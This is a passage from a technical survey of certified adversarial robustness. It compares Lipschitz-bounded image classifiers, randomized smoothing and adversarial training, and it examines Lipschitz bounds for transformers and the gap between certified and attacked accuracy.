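The result for depth is doubtful because Hu and colleagues report two different CRAs for the largest network in the last column, which has 128 blocks of width 2,048. Its CRA is 26.8% in that column but 28.9% in a separate comparison of networks with a billion parameters, and they do not explain the difference. If the higher value is right, the last doubling of depth added 2.0 points, as much as a doubling through width. The separate comparison also led them to recommend 32 blocks, but its five networks differ by only 1.4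 points, less than the 2.1 points between the two results for this network.

On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of CRA at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

### Why larger networks lost CRA on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has about 1/25 as many training images as ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further on CIFAR-10 without adding data, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA eventually fell. At the larger radii, CRA had begun to fall by 256 million parameters. At a radius of 108/255, it was 43.3%, compared with 45.9% for the network a quarter of the size.

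Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting. The network learns to give its training images large margins, but new images don't get them.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, provide direct evidence that bounded networks can overfit in this way. They trained a fully connected network of AOL layers on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without the usual random crops and flips. They set the target margin in the loss to $\sqrt2$, enough to certify a radius of 1. Even at that radius, the network reached almost perfect CRA on the training images, but it did much worse on the test images. Huster and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that bounded networks underfit, but lack of capacity is not the main obstacle for these newer layers and this amount of data. Prach and Lampert do expect much larger datasets to need larger networks.

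### More training data

Prach and Lampert also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They doubled the number of epochs whenever they halved the data, so every network got the same amount of computation. **Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of CRA at 36/255.** Increasing only the computation helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CRA follows an S-shaped curve as the amount of data increases. It starts near the level of random guessing, rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, and flattens as it approaches 100%.

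Prach and Lampert explain the need for data by looking at which features a robust classifier can use. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

- Without the first 512 components, the images keep only about 2% of their variance, but an ordinary network still classifies about 85% of test images correctly. A bounded network can hardly use such faint patterns, because a small change to the image can erase them.
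- The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance. With these alone, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% CRA on the training images, but even an ordinary network classified only about 43% of test images correctly.
- With both groups of components but none of those in between, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy 35%.

A robust network therefore needs more examples than an ordinary one, because it has to find strong patterns that also hold for new images, whereas an ordinary network can generalize from faint ones.

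They prove that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an ordinary one. Suppose an input consists of $d-1$ coin tosses, each recorded as 1 or −1, and one tiny number. The label is an arbitrary function of the tosses, and the sign of the tiny number always matches it. A classifier that reads the tiny number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number. A robust classifier has to learn the label for each of the $2^{d-1}$ combinations of tosses separately, so the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with $d$. Photographs are a far less extreme case, since similar images usually have the same label.

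#### Generated images

Collecting more CIFAR-10 images by hand is slow, so several groups generate them with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. Adding generated images raised the CRA of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. Doubling the network's size then improved CRA at every radius, as we would expect if a shortage of data had caused the earlier decline.

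Generated images seem to help less than real ones. The experiments with logit annealing used 4 million generated images, 80 times the size of the real training set. At 5 points per doubling, that increase of more than six doublings would add over 30 points, but LipNeXt gained 6.0, closer to the effect of one doubling. The curve's flattening at high CRA may explain part of the shortfall. However, Prach and Lampert report that their own trend continued when they added generated images.

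The benefit also varies between networks. Menon and colleagues gained only 2.0 points from generated images on CIFAR-10 with LipShiFT, a bounded version of a vision transformer that shifts channels instead of using attention. On ImageNet, generated images added 3.1 points to BRONet's CRA. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet result for LipNeXt with generated images, so it isn't known whether the gains from LipNeXt and from generated images add together.

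### Architecture and loss

The fairest test of LipNeXt's architecture compares its smallest version with BRONet, which has about the same number of parameters. Without generated images in training, LipNeXt's CRA at 36/255 is higher by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. The two networks use different losses, EMMA and logit annealing, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

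On CIFAR-10, these differences are much smaller than the effect of generated images. Replacing one type of 1-Lipschitz layer with another in the same kind of network changed CRA by at most two points, and logit annealing changed it by at most 1.2 points at this radius.

An unsuitable architecture can still lower certified robust accuracy (CRA) considerably. With generated training images, LipShiFT reached a CRA of 65.2% on CIFAR-10, while Menon and colleagues list 78.1% for a version of LiResNet that also has 49 million parameters.

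Switching from an ordinary loss to a margin loss has a much larger effect than switching between margin losses. Prach and Lampert built one architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% CRA, depending only on the loss. A bounded architecture can therefore generalize well when it isn't trained for robustness.

### Randomized smoothing at the same radius

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certified robustness in the Euclidean norm. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing is far ahead:

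| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 | Network runs per certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | Certain, if the arithmetic is accurate |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing | 79% | 64% | About 10,000 | Up to a 0.1% chance of error |

The smoothing result comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Their method builds on a 2022 design by Carlini and others, which adds one step to ordinary smoothing. A diffusion model removes most of the noise from each noisy copy before the classifier votes on it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier, so the smoothing guarantee applies to the pair without further conditions.

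If the true noise is $\sigma\epsilon$ and the diffusion model estimates it as $\sigma\hat\epsilon$, the classifier receives

$$x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

instead of the clean image $x$. The error moves images away from those on which the classifier trained. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore use gradient steps to find noise that causes especially misleading errors, and train the classifier further on the results. This raised the certified share from 59% for the better of Carlini's two versions to 64%.

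The 64% comes from certifying only 100 ImageNet photographs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 54% to 73%, and the improvement over 59% could be due to chance. The lead over LipNeXt's 22.4% is too large to be due to chance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses 250 photographs, which is still too few to establish an advantage of two or three points.

Pretraining accounts for some of smoothing's lead. Hedayatnia and colleagues start from a pretrained classifier with 87 million parameters and a pretrained diffusion model with 552 million. Smoothing can use the best available pretrained models, whereas a Lipschitz network has to satisfy its bound throughout training. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

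#### How the number of runs limits the radius

Smoothing is itself a way of enforcing a Lipschitz bound. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets a given class, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. Brau and colleagues point out that $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the base classifier. If we count all votes for other classes against the winner, the certified radius is

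$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$, certifying a radius of 1 requires $\Phi^{-1}(p)=2$, so the winning class needs 97.7% of the votes. In the earlier example with a 90% share, this formula gives a radius of 0.64 instead of the rougher 0.5.

The votes give only an estimate of $p$. If all $N$ votes agree and the permitted chance of error is $\alpha$, they show only that $p$ is at least $\alpha^{1/N}$. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, this bound is 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.6 for $\sigma=0.5$. Ten times as many votes would raise the limit only to 1.9. Certifying a radius of 2 therefore requires more noise, and for such radii the clean accuracy reported by Hedayatnia and colleagues drops from 79% to 68%.

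Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing this chance takes many more runs. The second claim seems not to hold for images on which all the votes agree. The bound on $p$ is then $\alpha^{1/N}$, so doubling $N$ while squaring $\alpha$, from one in a thousand to one in a million, leaves the bound unchanged.

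The thousands of runs needed to certify each image are a more serious obstacle. A camera system that classifies 30 frames per second would need about 300,000 runs per second to certify every frame. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification, using a linear approximation of the network around each image. At that speed, each frame would still take the equivalent of about 1,000 runs.

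#### Smaller radii

Lipschitz networks are more competitive with smoothing on CIFAR-10. Hedayatnia and colleagues list certified accuracies for smoothing at two radii, 74.9% at 0.25 and 63.4% at 0.5, both from a 2019 method called SmoothAdv. Any image certified at 0.5 is also certified at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), so smoothing certifies at least 63.4% of images there, compared with 55.8% for the best LipNeXt model.

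At a radius of 36/255, the order may be reversed. LipNeXt trained with generated images has a certified accuracy of 81.7%. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is between 74.9% and 84.3%, its clean accuracy, so the published figures don't show which method is ahead.

Smoothing is currently the better choice for users who need a large radius and can wait for thousands of runs. Lipschitz networks are more practical for users who need an immediate certificate for every prediction, which is why Prach and Lampert regard these networks as the most practical way to get guarantees.

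### Adversarial training

Brau and colleagues give 74% accuracy under attack as the best CIFAR-10 result for adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. Accuracy under attack measures something different from CRA, so this result is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's similar CRA of 73.2% without generated images.

The 74% refers to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, usually with a radius of 8/255. This radius lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps of 1/255. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about 12 times LipNeXt's Euclidean radius of 36/255. But the Euclidean radius allows a single value to change by 36 steps, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Converted to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, LipNeXt's certified radius is only 0.65/255, less than one step per value.

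The 74% also carries no guarantee, because a better attack could lower it, whereas no attack can reduce CRA.

Adversarial training makes a classifier resist known attacks over a much larger region than the usual certificates cover. It places no limits on the architecture, and each prediction takes a single run of the network. When a proof isn't necessary and the expected changes to each pixel are small, it may protect a classifier better than a certificate with a tiny radius.

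Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. The network that reached 74% was trained on 300 million generated images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. According to Brau and colleagues, the scaling law from the same study predicts a ceiling of about 90%, which would take around $10^{30}$ operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many.

### What the radii cover

A perturbation at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one brightness step, which nobody could see. Stored images allow only whole steps, so an attacker limited to this radius could change at most $36^2=1{,}296$ of the 3,072 values, by one step each.

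The same radius, 36/255, covers even less on ImageNet, because a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Rounding them to whole brightness steps typically moves the photograph by a Euclidean distance of about 0.44, three times that radius. A radius of 1 is larger than this rounding error but doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and so moves the image by 1.73.

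Changes this small can still fool an ordinary network. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues show that a change of about 0.07, half of 36/255, flips the prediction of a standard 56-layer network. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. The certificate therefore rules out failures that do occur, but only those caused by the least visible changes.

Many ordinary changes to an image fall outside all these radii. Increasing every value of an ImageNet photograph by 1% of the full range moves it by 3.9. Rotation, blur, fog and a sticker on a road sign usually move it much further. A network may handle such changes well, but its certificate does not cover them. A norm-ball certificate also does not cover attacks on the training data or objects outside the known classes.

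Certificates can use distances other than Euclidean when the threat is different. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for text based on the number of edits an attacker makes. For images, a certificate against rotation or stickers would also need a suitable measure of change, because a Euclidean radius large enough to include them would also include changes that turn one object into another.

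## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of transformers

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Its layers alternate between self-attention, which passes information between tokens, and small ordinary networks that process each token separately. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a small network's layers gives a bound for that network, but standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

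### Why dot-product attention is unbounded

For each token $x_i$, self-attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens:

$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,W_Vx_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each token into a query, a key and a value, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query. Unlike the fixed weights of a linear layer, the weights $P_{ij}$ depend on products of tokens.

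Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this layer has no finite constant in any $\ell_p$ norm. Two tokens are enough to see why. Let each token be a single number and set all the learned weights to 1. The first output is then

$$f_1=\frac{x_1e^{x_1^2}+x_2e^{x_1x_2}}{e^{x_1^2}+e^{x_1x_2}} .$$

At $x_1=0$ both tokens get weight ½, and the output's slope with respect to $x_1$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14x_2^2$. If $x_2=10$, the slope is 25.5, and moving $x_1$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 5 to 7.3. If $x_2=100$, the slope is about 2,500. A small change in one token shifts the attention weights, which changes the output a lot when the tokens are far apart. In the general proof, the growing term is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights.

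If both numbers stay between $-r$ and $r$, the slope at $x_1=0$ is at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac14r^2$. In general, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Castin and others for explicit bounds when the inputs lie in a ball of radius $r$. Luo and colleagues note that known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens, and Kim and colleagues warn that a finite constant may still be too large to be useful. In a deep network, the range of each layer's inputs also depends on the weights of all the layers before it.

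Layer normalization, which most transformers use to keep signals at a steady size, has the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it is steepest when the entries are nearly equal. For example, it turns $(0.001,-0.001)$ into $(1,-1)$ and $(-0.001,0.001)$ into $(-1,1)$, magnifying the difference a thousandfold. Implementations usually divide by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ instead of the standard deviation $\sigma$, which limits the Euclidean constant to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ times the largest learned scale. With a scale of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, a common choice, this limit is about 316. Twenty-four such layers would contribute a factor of about $10^{60}$ to a product bound.

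With a positive $\epsilon$, layer normalization also keeps its outputs within a fixed range. A transformer that normalizes the tokens before every attention layer therefore has a finite global Lipschitz constant, although *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* concludes from the result on attention that transformers have no such constant.

### Replacing the dot product

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance, so that the weight $P_{ij}$ is proportional to

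$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_Qx_i-W_Kx_j\|^2}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

and they require $W_Q=W_K$. The distance from a token to itself is then always zero, so a token far away gets almost no weight. In the two-token example, the slope of the first output with respect to $x_1$ never exceeds 1.31, however far apart the tokens are. Without the condition $W_Q=W_K$, the layer again has no finite constant.

The proved Euclidean bound still grows with the number of tokens $N$, roughly like $\sqrt N\ln N$. For 1,000 tokens and one attention head (a single copy of the attention calculation) with $d=64$ and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 74 per layer. Kim and colleagues suspect that the true Lipschitz constant grows more slowly. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, their bound grows only like $\ln N$, and the largest Jacobian norms they found by search grew at a similar rate.

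*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the dot product but first divides every query, key and value $v$ by $\sqrt{\|v\|^2+\epsilon}$. The score then depends on the cosine of the angle between query and key, so large tokens can't produce large scores. It also replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

LipsFormer's other change concerns skip connections. Even if $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, 24 blocks that compute $x+f(x)$ could magnify a change in the input 17 million times. LipsFormer computes $x+\alpha f(x)$ instead. With $M$ blocks, $\alpha=1/M$ and a constant of at most $\kappa$ for each $f$, the bound is

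$$\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{M}\right)^M\le e^\kappa .$$

This no longer grows with depth, but $\kappa$ can be very large. The proved bound for cosine attention contains the term $2N(N-1)\tau\|W_K\|_2/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\tau$ multiplies the scores. For 128 tokens, $\tau=12$, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and $\|W_K\|_2=1$, that term is about 390 million. Qi and colleagues also enforce their limits only at the start of training, after which the weights and $\alpha$ can grow.

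A 2024 paper by Large and others divides the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$ and replaces the skip connection with the weighted average $(1-\tfrac1M)x+\tfrac1Mf(x)$. It measures sizes by the root mean square (RMS), the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. If all tokens and weight matrices have norms of at most 1 on this scale, each block is 1-Lipschitz, and so is any stack of blocks.

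Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use attention to subtract from a token $x$ instead of adding to it:

$$x\mapsto x-\eta\sum_jP_j\,Ay_j,\qquad P_j\propto e^{x^\top Ay_j}.$$

Here the $y_j$ are the tokens of the context and $A$ is a learned matrix. The Jacobian with respect to $x$ is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. If these vectors have length at most $R$, the eigenvalues of $C$ lie between 0 and $R^2$. The layer is then 1-Lipschitz in $x$ when $\eta\le2/R^2$, for the same reason as the convex potential layer.

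This limit of 1 covers changes to $x$ while the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, Furuya and colleagues prove only that the constant is finite. They also prove that these networks can approximate any single-output function that obeys both kinds of limit. As in Murari and colleagues' first theorem, the initial linear map has no norm limit of its own.

Image classifiers can avoid the problem by replacing attention with channel shifts, as LipShiFT and LipNeXt do. Menon and colleagues compare LipShiFT with CertViT, a 2023 vision transformer with distance-based attention, at a radius of 36/255 and without generated images:

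| Dataset | CertViT, clean accuracy / CRA | LipShiFT, clean accuracy / CRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1 / 33.1 | 71.8 / 63.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 43.3 / 34.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.3 / 2.3 | 36.2 / 28.1 |

CertViT shrinks the weights of a pretrained network, so attention isn't the only difference. The LipShiFT figures also need checking, because Menon and colleagues multiply their bound by $1-P$, where $P$ is the share of signals that dropout switches off at random during training. This is valid only if the deployed network scales its signals down by the same factor, which PyTorch's standard dropout layer doesn't do.

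### Enforcing a bound throughout training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, train language models whose weight matrices stay within a chosen norm from start to finish. They compare seven ways to limit the norm, including two versions of their own "spectral cap":

| Constraint | Effect on the singular values | Does it keep a preset limit? |
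|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all by the same factor | Yes, with the Muon optimizer |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks only the largest | No |
| Spectral normalization | Rescales all so that the largest equals the limit | Yes, if the computed norm is accurate |
| Stiefel projection | Moves all towards the limit | Yes, in their test |
| Spectral hammer | Sets the largest to the limit | No, because several can grow at once |
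| Spectral soft cap | Shrinks large values, barely changes small ones | Yes, with Muon |
| Spectral hard cap | Approximately cuts off values at the limit | In their test, but errors can build up late in training |

The soft cap applies two polynomials in a row, $x-\alpha x^3$ and then $x+\alpha x^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.37, while 0.5 becomes 0.499. Applying them to the singular values of a matrix $W$ requires only matrix multiplications, because the singular values of $WW^\top W$ are the cubes of those of $W$.

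Muon is an optimizer that makes each update matrix nearly orthogonal before applying it. With learning rate $\eta$, the update's norm is at most $\eta$. If weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$ at each step, a matrix of norm $w$ has a norm of at most $(1-\lambda\eta)w+\eta$ after the step. This bound equals $w$ when $w=1/\lambda$, so a norm that starts below $1/\lambda$ (10 for $\lambda=0.1$) never exceeds it.

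AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, has no such limit. It typically changes each weight by an amount close to $\eta$, and if all the changes in a 256 × 256 matrix have the same sign, the update has norm $256\eta$. In 1,600 runs with small image classifiers and 800 with small transformers, weight decay and spectral normalization reached a lower loss at a given Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that Muon did better because it limits the norm of each update.

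Two CIFAR-10 classifiers had about 45% accuracy, but the Lipschitz bound was 15.2 for the one trained with Muon and the soft cap, and 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. These bounds use RMS norms and, with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, are equivalent to 0.87 and 435 in Euclidean norms. The network with the smaller bound also kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack, though Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy.

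#### Calculating the bound

The transformers use the rescaled attention and weighted averages of Large and others, without layer normalization. The distance between two inputs is the largest RMS difference at any token position. The calculation has two passes:

1. Starting from embeddings with an RMS of at most 1, bound the size $r$ of the tokens that enter each block.
2. Starting from $L=1$, update the Lipschitz bound at each block with $L\leftarrow(1-\alpha)L+\alpha L\,L_{\text{block}}$, where $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of blocks.

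If every weight matrix has norm $\sigma$, the theorem gives an attention block the bound $\sigma^2\max(1,\sigma^2r^2)$. With $\sigma=r=1$ this is 1, so the bound does not grow with depth. With $\sigma=16$ and $r=1$ it is 65,536, and the first attention block in a 24-block network alone multiplies $L$ by about 2,700. Larger weights also raise the bound on $r$ for later blocks, and the attention bound depends on $r^2$.

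In the feedforward networks between attention layers, the paper divides the GELU activation by its maximum slope, 1.1289, to make it 1-Lipschitz. Its formula for $L_{\text{block}}$ then mistakenly divides by 1.1289 again. If the software does the same, the reported bounds are too low by at most a factor of 1.1289 for each of these networks.

#### Accuracy at each bound

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained to predict the works of Shakespeare one character at a time, reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A standard baseline has a loss of 1.47, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may be poorly tuned. Their lowest loss was 1.20, with a bound of 6.02.

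Internet text was much harder. The next table gives results for transformers with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly. All the networks trained on 0.7 billion tokens except the one in the last row, which trained on 2.8 billion.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
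| Norm limit 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Norm limit 8, hard cap | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Norm limit 8, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Norm limit 8, spectral normalization | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Norm limit 16, spectral normalization | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

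Matching the baseline required a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much text. Spectral normalization, which used approximate norms, also let the true norms exceed their limit by about 10%. The entry for LipsFormer is too low for long texts, because Newhouse and colleagues use the size of an attention head, 128, where the formula requires the number of tokens.

**A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to certify robustness in practice.** Even with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be below $10^{-263}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so any nonzero change to an embedding in that arithmetic would be too large for the certificate to cover.

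The measured activations suggest that the bound is also extremely loose. With a norm limit of 16, the first pass of the calculation allows signals to grow about tenfold at each of the 24 blocks, or by about $10^{25}$ in total. The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. This measurement doesn't give an upper limit on $L$, because a network with small activations can still change steeply between one input and the next.

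### Stable training without a certificate

Most work on Lipschitz transformers aims to stabilize training, where the evidence of a benefit is stronger. Training becomes unstable when signals or gradients explode on the training data, so a constraint can help even if the proved bound is useless.

With a fixed learning rate, Kim and colleagues could train distance-based transformers with up to 18 layers, but dot-product transformers with no more than 10. LipsFormer trained without the usual warm-up period of small learning rates and reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for a similar standard transformer. Training diverged when Qi and colleagues put dot-product attention back into LipsFormer. Newhouse and colleagues trained networks with constrained weights and no layer normalization, and the same architecture diverged without the constraints.

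Developers of very large models use related constraints. Newhouse and colleagues point to MuonClip, which Moonshot AI used in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. MuonClip constrains the query and key weights to stop attention scores from exploding, but it doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) uses an optimizer with a Lipschitz constraint to train language models on "impossible" languages, and it too treats the Lipschitz constant as a measure of stability.

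### What a distance between texts would have to mean

A robustness certificate for text would need a definition of distance between inputs as well as a small Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness has no meaning without a chosen distance. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but the smallest possible change to a text replaces, inserts or deletes a whole character or token.

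If a transformer has no biases and its input is a list of embeddings, each with an RMS of 1, a certificate based on its global Lipschitz constant $L$ can't cover replacing one token with another whose embedding is perpendicular to it, even if $L$ is tiny. An all-zero input gives all-zero scores, so the scores for any text have an RMS of at most $L$. This limits the margin $M$, and the certified radius $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$, converted to RMS units, can never exceed 1, but two perpendicular embeddings are 1.41 apart. Inserting a word is even harder to certify, because it moves every later token to a new position.

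Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. If one edit can change the gap between two scores by at most $K$, then fewer than $M/K$ edits cannot change a prediction with a margin of $M$. However, inserting "not" into a film review is a single edit that should reverse the answer, so a classifier that is provably unaffected by any single edit would get either the original or the edited review wrong.

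Furuya and colleagues measure changes to the context with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the tokens have to move to turn one context into the other. In a text of 1,000 tokens, replacing one token with another at distance 1 changes the context by 0.001. For that replacement to change the output by 1, the Lipschitz constant has to be at least 1,000. Unless the tokens encode their positions, this distance also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input.

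A useful distance would be small between paraphrases and large between a sentence and its negation. Measuring it automatically would probably require another language model, and the certificate would then depend on how that model compares meanings.

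## Checking certificates against attacks

A certificate gives a distance within which a prediction cannot change, and a successful attack gives a distance at which it does change. Computing both distances for the same images bounds the network's robustness from below and above. It can also expose a false certificate, if an attack succeeds within the certified distance.

### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

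Suppose a network classifies an image correctly, with a valid certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. No change of size up to $\varepsilon$ then alters the prediction, so the image also counts towards true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. And if no harmful change exists within the ball, no attack can find one, so every truly robust image also counts towards accuracy under attack. Therefore

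$$\text{CRA}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) give the same ordering and note that finding an image's true radius is NP-hard. The ordering holds only if the network, test images, norm and radius are the same throughout.

The earlier classifier, which has the single score $|x|-1$ and answers "far" when the score is positive, shows how the three numbers can differ. The certificate uses the product bound of 2 instead of the exact constant of 1. The attack tries ten random changes of size at most $\varepsilon = 1$. The correct answer for all five test inputs is "far".

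| Input | Certified radius | Real distance to a change of answer | Certified at 1 | Robust at 1 | Survives the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| 0.5 | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | No | No | No |

Clean accuracy is 80%, accuracy under attack is 60%, true robust accuracy is 40%, and certified robust accuracy (CRA) is 20%. At the input 1.9, only changes between −1 and −0.9 alter the answer, and the probability that ten random changes all miss that interval is 0.60.

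The loose bound and the weak attack each account for half of the 40-point gap between CRA and accuracy under attack. With the exact constant, the certified radius at 2.5 rises to 1.5, which raises CRA to 40%. An attack that follows the slope of the score finds the harmful change at 1.9, which lowers accuracy under attack to 40%.

If an image counts toward accuracy under attack only when it withstands every attack tried so far, adding a stronger attack can lower that accuracy but cannot raise it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper estimate of robustness.

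More test images don't make up for a weak attack. If a network still classifies 76% of 10,000 images correctly under attack, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.8 percentage points, and with a million images it would be about ±0.08. But the interval only describes accuracy under that attack. An attack that misses one in twenty vulnerable images will miss about the same fraction however large the test set is.

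Rescaling a network's scores can reveal a weak attack. Chiron and colleagues point out that rescaling leaves every certified radius unchanged, and it does not change true robust accuracy either. If accuracy under attack rises, the attack is missing adversarial examples, possibly because very large scores mask the gradients that a simple attack follows.

### Measured gaps in bounded networks

Lai and colleagues tested the medium-sized BRONet with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. All radii are Euclidean, and each pair gives CRA followed by accuracy under attack, in percent.

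| Radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 81.1 | 54.3 | 41.0 |
| 36/255 | 69.9 / 76.1 | 40.0 / 47.3 | 29.2 / 36.3 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 / 69.7 | 28.7 / 41.0 | 19.7 / 31.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 / 62.6 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 12.3 / 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grows from 6.2 points at the smallest radius to 22.2 at the largest, 108/255. If the certificates are valid, true robust accuracy at 108/255 is between 40.4% and 62.6%.

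Comparing radii at equal accuracy is more informative than subtracting percentages. The CIFAR-10 network keeps 69.7% accuracy under attack at 72/255, almost the same as its CRA at 36/255, so the attack needs about twice the radius to lower accuracy to the certified level. The factor is also about two on CIFAR-100 and roughly 2.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. These factors are for whole test sets, and the factor for an individual image may be quite different.

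Even an exact value of $L$ and a perfect attack could leave a gap, because $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere and the network may be flatter near a given image. For example, the score $x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ has $L=3$. At $x=2$ the certified radius is $2/3$, but the score does not reach zero until the input has moved by 2. The BRONet gap could come from this effect, from a bound above $L$, from attacks that AutoAttack missed, or from all three. Most of it probably comes from the certificate, since AutoAttack is a demanding test and orthogonal layers keep the gradients it uses from vanishing, but the published percentages can't confirm this.

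Separating the causes requires improving one side at a time. If a tighter local bound raises CRA, the old certificate was loose. If more attack steps or restarts lower accuracy under attack, the old attack was weak. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries the first approach on a smoothed LiResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Accounting for the network's Lipschitz constant as well as the noise moved certified accuracy closer to accuracy under a PGD attack. The paper calls the adjusted figure an approximation, not a guarantee. It also says the attack should ideally target the smoothed classifier directly. Attacking the network without the noise would test a different classifier from the one the certificate covers.

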